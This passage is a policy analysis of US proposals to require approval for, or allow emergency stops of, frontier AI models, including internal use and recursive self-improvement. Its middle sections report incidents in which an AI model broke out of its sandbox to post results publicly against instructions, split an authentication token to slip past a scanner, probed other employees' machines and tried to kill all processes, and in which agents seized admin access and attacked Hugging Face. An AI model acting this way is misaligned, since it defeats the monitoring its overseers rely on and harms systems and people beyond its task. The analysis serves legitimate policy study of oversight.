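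The pause has no fixed end. Major federal rules often take years, and the department that would write these rules doesn't exist. A Congress or president who opposed the department could prolong the pause by denying the department money or staff. The industry would then have a reason to lobby for a functioning regulator if it wanted to resume work, which may be part of the bill's appeal to its supporters.

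Superintelligence itself would be permanently illegal, but its definition has changed between the sponsors' documents. The summary that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office issued on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The 23 September release refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

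The change from matching to exceeding could matter a great deal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. That term usually means AI that can equal people at most intellectual work, so if he was right, the September summary might have described a product already on sale. The later wording sets a higher threshold, but it leaves open whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert, and who would decide. A court would settle the matter using the bill's text, not either summary.

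The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Casar said on a press call that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, as reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. The objection is serious, because the sponsors' release says that AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI, and OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra deceptive. Casar has said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, but unless the department set a minimum level for each trait, a ban on the capacity to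 deceive could cover an ordinary chatbot.

Company decision-makers and people working on their own could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide. The government could seize intellectual property and other assets. Companies could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Alongside the approval rules, the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Vague definitions matter more when the punishment is prison, because careful engineers may avoid lawful work that is close to what the rules prohibit.

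*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, justifies legal compulsion by quoting earlier promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development if it outpaced their safeguards. It claims that none of the companies took meaningful steps to honour those promises. That claim was too strong even when it was published, because OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning in August. But OpenAI chose when to pause and when to resume, and the bill's sponsors want to end that arrangement.

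Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who support the bill. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours new technology, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs, productivity and lower prices (ITIF, 2026). It was responding to the September announcement, before the bill's text was public. Its argument is stronger against the pause than against the permanent ban, because the pause would delay near-term gains from better models, and most of those gains don't require a system that outperforms people at nearly everything.

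Other critics agree that there is a danger but dislike the proposed remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Opponents also warn that China would keep developing AI while American companies paused. Sanders replies that the two governments could negotiate limits, as Reagan and Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. The bill would direct the United States to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would begin without waiting for them.

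The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Tom's Guide reported that the bill was still in committee.

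## Approval before a company uses its own model

A public release happens on a known date, and if a company released a model without the required approval, the product itself would be the evidence. Internal use starts gradually. An engineer tries a checkpoint on a bug, a team connects it to the company's code, and some weeks later thousands of copies are running experiments. A law requiring approval for internal use would have to specify when in that process approval is needed and what officials are approving. It would also have to work when outsiders can't see a violation.

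### Reviews that companies run on themselves

Some developers already review certain internal uses of their models in advance. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant agents that only staff will use, if they are a big advance in ability. An internal group reviews reports on what the system can do and how well its safeguards work, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would review safety cases before large internal deployments of models that pass its thresholds for the ability to speed up AI research, as it already did before releases.

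Both reviews depend on how capable the model is, so a company could use a less capable model for a sensitive job without either review. The company also writes and applies the standard, and it benefits from approval.

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of the long-running model whose internal use it suspended. The company had limited and monitored staff access to the model, which had already disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out.

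One example came from an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for shrinking the adjustments made during training. OpenAI had told it to post results only to the company's Slack, but the contest rules required entrants to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest rules, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then publishing its method. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already copied the idea. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, built on the idea and credited the source.

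In another case the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that stored them. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never saw the whole string. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Any single step might have looked acceptable to a filter that checks one action at a time.

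OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes. It turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, because forgetting them had been part of the problem. It built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it so the user can decide whether to continue. It also gave staff better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement looks generous. In one missed case, the model explored other live machines under its user's account and tried, without success, to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill,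 which did no harm only because it timed out.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It did not publish the dates of the pause, the number of replays or the share of bad actions caught. OpenAI chose the cases and graded the results itself. It warned that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour.

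An approval rule would probably have changed little at the start, because OpenAI's tests had given officials no reason to refuse. It could have mattered more when OpenAI decided to restore access, because by then there was a record of failures, a list of repairs and a test of those repairs. Officials could have asked for a larger sample, an outside grader and a full list of what the monitor had missed. OpenAI's experience supports a rule that allows narrow, monitored access early and requires approval to widen access or to restore it after a serious failure.

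That kind of rule depends on the company noticing and admitting the failure. It also comes too late for an escape like the NanoGPT one, which happened during a test.

### Choosing the event that requires approval

The broadest trigger for approval would be a model's first use outside its test environment. It would cover models of any size, before anyone has connected them to something valuable. A company could avoid it by never declaring the test over, for example by having a model fix real bugs in the test environment and still calling it a trial.

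Lawmakers could close that gap by counting a run as use whenever the company keeps the output, for example by putting the code into a product. The rule would need a minimum size, or it would apply to a researcher who picked up one good idea from a test. It still would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running those agents for their test scores.

Another possible trigger for approval is giving a model access to the company's code and training systems. This targets models that could alter their successors or weaken the software that monitors them. Companies usually record who and what has permission to change these systems, so an official could check when the model got access. A company could avoid the trigger by having a person copy code the model wrote into the system.

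A model may be able to reach more than its permissions allow. OpenAI's long-running model published on GitHub without permission after an hour's work. A rule that requires approval based on a model's access would be reliable only if it covered everything the model could reach if it tried, and the company would have to attack its own sandbox to find out what that includes.

This trigger also misses dangerous work that has nothing to do with code. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), gives the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets.

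The law could instead require approval above a certain number of agents. People can read the work of ten agents but not of ten thousand, and computing records make agents fairly easy to count. But the number running at one moment is a poor measure of the work they do. Under a limit of 10,000 at once, a company could run 3,300 agents around the clock and get almost as many hours of work as 10,000 would do in an eight-hour day. A limit on agent-hours, or on the computation agents use, would be harder to get around. Neither limit would have stopped the GitHub post, and only about 1,200 agents used the message board behind the July attack.

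The remaining option is to measure the share of research that AI does. This measure most directly tracks the danger that research will speed up out of public view, because it covers all of a company's models together. It is also the easiest to manipulate. Suppose the limit is 50%, and AI leads 520 of a company's 1,000 research tasks. If the company adds 100 small tasks done by people to its list, the share drops from 52% to 47%, even though AI still leads the same 520 tasks.

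The share of work led by AI can also rise quickly. Anthropic's index of work led by Claude went from under 1% to 26% in six months of 2026, so a company reporting twice a year could pass a 25% limit between two reports. Officials would then be deciding on approval after the company had passed the limit. The share is better suited to deciding which companies need closer inspection.

Access to the model is the best trigger for approval, despite its gaps, because someone at the company has to grant it and the date is usually recorded. A simple registration at first use would let officials know which models exist.

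Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a more flexible trigger, though for disclosure rather than approval. A developer would report any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether the company called it a new model, a change to an old one, or a new form of training. The company could not avoid reporting a decision by relabelling it, but it would still judge which decisions were major, much as it judges what counts as "extensive" internal use in California.

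### Approving the model, the job or the company

Approving a model gives officials something definite to test, as drug approval does. But it is hard to decide when a company has a new model, because developers retrain their models, combine them and connect them to other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a definition covering every small change would be unworkable, while a looser one could easily miss the changes that matter.

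Reviewing one model at a time can also miss what several can do together. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer with one model that is good at acting alone but has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Either might pass a review, and the danger would come from connecting them.

Officials could instead approve particular uses of a model. A developer might need permission to use AI for work on its next model, but not for drafting contracts. This approach fits the problem well because the same model poses very different risks in those two uses.

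Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose use-based rules as the main way to regulate frontier AI. They argue that legislators can't foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model, and that users usually can't detect a hidden flaw that arose in training. They also point to a Texas bill, HB 1709, under which a small business might have had to write an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media.

These objections are much weaker when the user is the developer. It has the expertise to look for flaws, and the list of dangerous internal jobs is fairly short: building and testing new models, running the company's security and monitoring, and handling the weights. In practice, though, jobs are hard to separate. An agent with access to a shared code store may fix a payroll program and then edit training software. An approval for a job would also have to limit how capable the model doing it could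 be, or the company could switch to a much stronger model than officials had in mind.

Licensing the company avoids much of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI model that staff can retrain at any time is more like a bank's product than like a drug, which rarely changes in that way after it leaves the factory. Rules for the company could also cover dangers that no model review would find, such as theft of research secrets, sabotage by staff, or managers quietly removing an internal safeguard.

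One paper suggests, as an illustration, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It estimates that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. It takes no position on how strict the rules should be, and describes a range from simple disclosure to the system for nuclear power plants, which includes site licences, constant inspection and security clearances.

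A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, a trick like this would be obvious. But they admit they have no "very good answer" on how to regulate developers that spend far less than $1 billion if dangerous abilities spread to them.

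The choice of unit also determines how much work the authority has. Suppose a company uses four models internally, retrains each one every month, and uses them for five kinds of sensitive work.

| What officials approve | Decisions per year | What they can examine | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every new version of each model | 48 | A specific model | Models that are dangerous only in combination, or an approved model in a new job |
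| Every new version, separately for each job | 240 | A specific model with its tools and permissions | Problems that hurried reviewers overlook |
| Each job, for any model up to a stated level of ability | 5, if renewed yearly | The permissions and monitoring around the job | A model that is more capable than its tests showed |
| The company | 1, plus inspections | Security, staff and management | A bad decision between inspections |

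Exempting small changes from approval would reduce the number of decisions, but officials would then have to decide which changes were small. With a company licence, if officials found one unsafe use and their only remedy was to suspend the licence, they would have to shut down everything it covered or do nothing. The most workable arrangement is probably a company licence with separate approval for a few jobs, starting with work on the next model.

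### Bills against AI that builds AI

Several American politicians have singled out that job for special treatment. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans in September 2026 for a Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relays a CNBC report based on Khanna's summary of the bill. The bill would prohibit recursive self-improvement, as well as any model that, without human direction, alters its core objectives, its containment or its shutdown controls.

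The ban would last until federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved the activity, so it would become an approval requirement once the agency was ready. The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models and place independent auditors inside every frontier developer. Employees could face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system.

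If the bill defines deployment as giving a model to outsiders, as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act does, the licence would not cover internal use, and only the ban on self-improvement would apply to it. Khanna had not introduced the bill by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 4 December he repeated his call for a global pause on recursive self-improvement as part of a treaty with China, according to IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*.

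Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who won a Senate seat in November, wants a permanent ban on recursive self-improvement. His campaign's framework, *AI Under Control* (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026), published on 13 October, defines this as AI taking control of frontier AI research. He would also pause the training and release of the most powerful systems until independent scientists certified that they were safe. The framework would bar companies from "funding, hoarding or releasing" banned systems, and "hoarding" would cover a model that a company kept entirely to itself.

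El-Sayed's earlier platform, Abdul for U.S. Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), was less drastic. It called for AI used to build or improve other AI to face the same safety review as the models it produces. The platform also called for an agency to evaluate frontier models before deployment, so the two proposals together come close to requiring approval before a company uses its own model to develop AI. This version needs no definition of self-improvement, but it could cover many ordinary programming tools.

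The platform also included a proposal to limit agents' ability to create other agents. Agents routinely start helpers to handle parts of a task, so lawmakers would have to specify how many to allow.

Other proposals would gather information first. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask developers for their own measurements of AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work is done without human review, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement" promptly, Crowell & Moring reports. Companies could continue this work under either proposal, but a later Congress would have better evidence for deciding what limits to set.

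### Whether "capable of recursive self-improvement" can be a legal line

Khanna has described the AI he is targeting in several ways. In a video on 12 September he spoke of AI that can "improve itself and exceed human capability", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Two weeks later he told NBC that he meant AI that people no longer train and that "can train itself". IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that he also said nobody can build this yet.

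Reports of Khanna's bill also differ slightly. Stan says it would ban a model that improved itself or changed its own controls. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes a ban on AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input. If the final text used "and", the ban wouldn't cover a model that did only one of these things.

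Whether a ban would cover the NanoGPT episode depends on the law's wording. In that episode, OpenAI's model found a better way to train a language model, and a rival company's model then built on the discovery. A ban on models that can help improve AI would cover OpenAI's model, which had already demonstrated that ability in public, along with much of the industry's daily work. A ban only on AI that trains itself without people would cover nothing that exists, and it would allow the NanoGPT episode because people set the task and the program being trained was tiny.

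The phrase "capable of" favors the broad version of the law. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a model that can write training software can help build its successor. Crowell & Moring reports that the Sanders–Casar bill lists the ability to accelerate AI research as a criterion for superintelligence. The sponsors' summaries define superintelligence differently, so the law firm may be describing the bill's separate list of warning signs. Either way, a ban on anything that speeds up AI research would apply to a good coding assistant.

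A model's ability to train other models also depends on its set-up. A model that can't train anything without spare computing power might be able to with 10,000 chips and permission to use them. An official testing for this ability would have to supply the chips or guess the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers have a reason not to look for danger if finding it would bring them under regulation.

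A narrower rule would ban only "fully autonomous" self-improvement, which is the position of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. OpenAI and Anthropic both say this isn't happening today, so the ban would disrupt little current work. It would also be easy to avoid, since having one person approve the AI's decisions would make the process less than fully autonomous. An engineer who approved 400 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day would have an average of 72 seconds for each, and so would have little control over the result.

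Lawmakers could write a better rule by listing specific acts. AI would need a named person's approval before starting a training run above a set size; changing the software that scores a model in training; altering monitoring, permissions or shutdown controls; or putting a new model to work inside the company. These acts usually leave records, so an inspector could check who approved them and how long the review took.

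Part of Khanna's ban takes this form, because it covers models that change their own containment or shutdown controls. "Core objectives" is harder to put in this form, because a model has no file that lists its goals. The law could refer instead to the scoring software and written instructions that shape the model's behaviour.

Congress would also have to decide whether a company breaks the law when its model does one of these things against the company's wishes. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal service without authorization. Strict liability would push companies to build stronger barriers, but it might also discourage them from reporting escapes. A lighter penalty for companies that report promptly would reduce that problem.

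Even a well-drafted list would not slow research much, because a company could let AI do nearly all the work and have people approve only the listed steps. If the reviews were genuine, that might satisfy someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, but not El-Sayed, who wants development to stop until independent scientists have certified that it is safe.

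## Letting work start and ordering it to stop: the main alternative to approval

A government can let AI work start without approval but keep the power to stop it. The most detailed American plan of this kind is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Companies would report on their models and hire outside checkers, and in an emergency the Secretary of Commerce could suspend training, release or internal use. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

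### Reports and audits

Under the bill, a large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it decides whether to use a model internally or release it. California's law applies a similar duty only to "extensive" internal use, but the bill has no such limit. The company would set its own risk thresholds, within minimum requirements written by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If those requirements included particular tests before staff could use a model, the company would in effect be running its own approval process. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework, and each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

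Every three months, the company would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It could propose a different schedule, but the Under Secretary would have to agree.

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Loss of control over a model would qualify even if nobody was hurt, so the 2026 incidents would be easier to classify as reportable than under the state laws. However, the bill doesn't define loss of control, so it's unclear whether an agent that got out of a test network for an hour would count.

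The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use. It would report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months, and within seven days if it found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

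When an IVO recommends a fix, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then has a week to judge whether that is enough. The bill sets no penalty for doing too little, though the department's regulations might add a duty to act. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, asked for tools to make companies close such gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

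The IVOs would also start late. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first IVO with room for clients is licensed, companies have a year to hire one. Even if that licence came on day 180, no company would need an IVO until about 18 months after the bill became law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do this checking itself at first, because no private market for it exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar concern about another federal proposal, which relied on certified assessors and test methods that had yet to be developed. The emergency power has no waiting period, so the Secretary might have to use it for more than a year before the assessors meant to warn of danger were in place.

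### Why the filing rule is registration

One sentence in the bill looks like an approval requirement. Under it, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. Operating a model would include using it internally.

The disclosure statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners, and the people officials should contact. It contains nothing about any model, training run or safety test. The Under Secretary would collect a fee and publish a list of the companies that had filed, but could not reject a statement on the grounds that the planned work looked dangerous. A company could file and start its largest training run the same day. It would normally renew its statement once a year, no matter how many models it had trained in the meantime.

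The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year. That is small for a company that, by the bill's definition of a large developer, has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. To turn the rule into an approval requirement, Congress would have to require information about the planned work and let officials refuse permission for it. The filing still helps officials stop work, because an emergency order takes effect when they serve it on the developer, and they would already know whom to contact.

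### One emergency order, day by day

Suppose that on 1 March an IVO concludes that a model a company uses only for its own research poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The model has learned to get around the company's monitoring and could launch a major cyberattack. Section 8 of the bill would produce a sequence like this if the Secretary chose to act quickly:

| Date | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
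| 1 March | The IVO reaches its conclusion | It must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable |
| 4 March | The IVO's time runs out | 72 hours at most |
| 5 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order, and it takes effect | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk is enough |
| 15 March | The company requests a hearing on the last possible day | 10 days after service |
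| 14 April | The Secretary's decision on the hearing is due | 30 days after the request |
| 17 April | The Secretary issues a final order | It requires a written finding, and the provisional order must still be in force |
| 19 April | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final order | 45 days after service |
| 16 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days after issue |
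| 14 October | A first renewal lapses | Up to 90 more days, on a new finding |

The Secretary does not have to act on the IVO's referral. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The order can be narrow. For example, it might bar the company from using the model to develop the model's successor while letting staff continue to test the current one.

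The order would normally cover later versions of the model, including any that the company had fine-tuned or merged with another model, and new models trained largely on the original's outputs. The company therefore couldn't escape the order by retraining, which solves a problem that approval rules have with models that change every few weeks.

At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not." The Secretary also chooses who runs the hearing.

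No court may review the provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. In the example, the company would wait 43 days before it could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would then have 10 days to set a timetable. The model would stay suspended during the case unless the judge decided otherwise, and the judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court would rule on whether it had been justified.

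The deadlines favor the company. If the final order isn't ready by 19 April, the company can resume work, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order without materially different facts. The company can shorten this time by requesting a hearing at once. If it requested one on 5 March, the decision would be due by 4 April and the provisional order would lapse by 11 April.

The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, but each would need a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the company met its conditions or the danger had passed. A company could also ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who did so wilfully could face 10 years in prison. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days.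 The public might not learn of an order for weeks, because the bill requires the publication of final orders but not provisional ones.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials couldn't use another law for that purpose unless it expressly mentioned Section 8. A later Congress could still require approval, but it would have to make clear how that requirement relates to Section 8.

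### How close the danger must be

To use the emergency power, the Secretary must find a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The risk must also be imminent, meaning "present or impending".

Read literally, this requires only that the risk be present, so the Secretary could act against a model that already had a material chance of causing mass harm, even if nobody expected the harm for a year. A company would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court might agree. The choice of reading matters a great deal for internal use, where the main worry is a model that slowly gains influence over its successors. The literal reading could let the Secretary act early in that process, while a reading that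 requires the harm itself to be near might not allow action until very late.

On the narrower reading, Section 8 would probably not have stopped the July attack. OpenAI might well have had to file incident reports on the warning signs its staff saw beforehand, but officials would have struggled to predict from them 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. In response to the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the bill to include rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Such rules would target the containment failure without anyone having to forecast a catastrophe.

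The emergency power also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. A later model trained below the threshold would therefore be outside the power, even if it matched today's frontier models.

Reports from inside the company could give officials earlier warning. Any member of the public, including an employee, could report a critical safety incident confidentially. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill provides no way for whistleblowers to report violations of its rules. An employee who saw managers ignoring the company's framework before any incident occurred would have no official channel under the bill for reporting it.

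### Trahan's November changes

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill. The new version would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal rules and displace only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July version would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, displacing much of what California, New York and Illinois have passed.

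The outline includes corrective orders. If these let officials require a particular fix before a danger becomes imminent, they would add the missing step between an IVO's advice and an emergency suspension. Their value would depend on what officials had to prove and how quickly a company could appeal. Trahan had not published the text of a bill by 26 November.

The outline also includes disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. The July bill has a gap there. Its list of catastrophic risks covers weapons, unsupervised crimes and cyberattacks, and models that evade control, but not faster AI research. A company could therefore hand most of its research to AI and report nothing about it if it saw no way this could lead to one of the listed disasters. Officials would learn from disclosures how much research AI was doing, but disclosure wouldn't give them the power to stop it.

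Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes by 1 December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes it easier to pass the bill in the House. President Trump could still veto it. His June order explicitly rejected mandatory licensing, but his position on a stop power is less clear because that isn't licensing.

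### Rival stop powers

Three other proposals differ mainly in who decides and how much harm must come first.

| Proposal | Who may order a stop | On what finding | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, on a preliminary determination at first | Yes, and training |
| Anthropic's draft, reported October 2026 | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Apparently, since it covers a model's "release or use" |
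| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced July 2026 | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | A loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Not for models kept inside the company |
| Senate negotiators' draft, reported September 2026 | The government, with its exact powers unsettled | That a model is unsafe | No sign of it, since the reported power is to block release |

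In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer also released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, but it lacks the legal wording needed for a close comparison.

Anthropic's draft uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act but a shorter list of dangers. It counts only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report. The FRONTIER Act also counts chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

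Under Anthropic's plan, a judge would decide before the company had to stop. The FRONTIER Act would involve a judge only after the Secretary issued a final order, which could be 45 days after the company had to stop. Anthropic's version gives companies more protection against a mistaken or unfair order, but officials would need evidence they could present in court before they could stop anything. If the draft allows temporary orders, this need not take long, since federal judges can issue them within hours in urgent cases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

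Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to keep a working ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The incidents that would trigger an order, described in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, involve far less harm than the FRONTIER Act requires, but the harm must already have happened unless there has been a loss of control. Companies without a kill switch could pay $2 million a day, and those that defied a shutdown order $20 million, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

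The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't have covered the July breach that led to it. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the act applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach came out of a test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The act also covers only systems that bring in at least $500 million a year, which would exclude a model with no customers.

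The kill switch requirement would still fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't expressly require companies to test that they can shut a model down. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September. If the government ordered a company to stop a run after such a failure, the run would continue until engineers found another way to stop it. Congress could combine the bills by applying the kill switch requirement to internal models and tests.

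The Senate draft is the least settled of these proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a legal duty to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. This duty of care might influence how a company trains a model, but none of the reported terms would let officials halt training.

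### What approval would add

A stop power places very little burden on routine work. A company could start hundreds of training runs and internal projects without waiting for an official, and only those that looked dangerous would face an order. It also lets officials judge a model that exists, whereas an approval requirement makes them decide earlier, with less evidence.

Few people would want an approval gate without a stop power behind it, so the useful comparison is between a stop power alone and both together. For each piece of work that officials review, adding a gate prevents harm worth roughly

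p × H × g × (1 − s)

where p is the chance that the work would cause serious harm, H is the cost of that harm, g is the chance that reviewers would catch the danger in advance, and s is the chance that a later stop order would prevent the harm. Suppose one piece of work in 1,000 would cause $10 billion in harm, reviewers would catch 30% of such cases, and stop orders would prevent 20%. The gate is then worth 0.001 × $10 billion × 0.3 × 0.8, or $2.4 million per review. If stop orders prevented 90% of the harm, it would be worth $300,000. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that reviewers and later monitoring catch different cases. If they tend to catch the same ones, a gate adds less.

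The formula gives different results for different dangers. A stop order does almost nothing after someone has stolen a model's weights, so s is close to zero, but inspectors can check a company's security in advance, so g is fairly high. Approval before training is therefore most valuable as a check on security. For a model with hidden goals, g is low because the model may behave well in tests. Officials get better evidence from its behaviour in use, so a stop power looks relatively stronger, unless the model also hides its goals in use or does the harm before anyone can react.

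A government order could not arrive in time to stop an attack that takes hours. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. If an IVO had recognised the danger when the attack began and taken its full 72 hours to refer it, the attack would have ended before the Secretary was told. Dangers this fast need automatic stops inside the company. A government stop power is most useful when the danger lasts for weeks and the company refuses to act, for example when managers keep using a misaligned model because it is putting them ahead in a research race. Approval in advance would also help in that case, but only if the danger was visible at the start.

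The two approaches also differ in who has to prove their case. An applicant for approval has to show that the work is safe enough, so unclear evidence keeps the work from starting. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to show that the danger is imminent, so unclear evidence lets the work continue. Much of the evidence about frontier models is unclear, so this choice may matter more than the length of any deadline. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by letting most work proceed and requiring companies to prove safety only for the few jobs where a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

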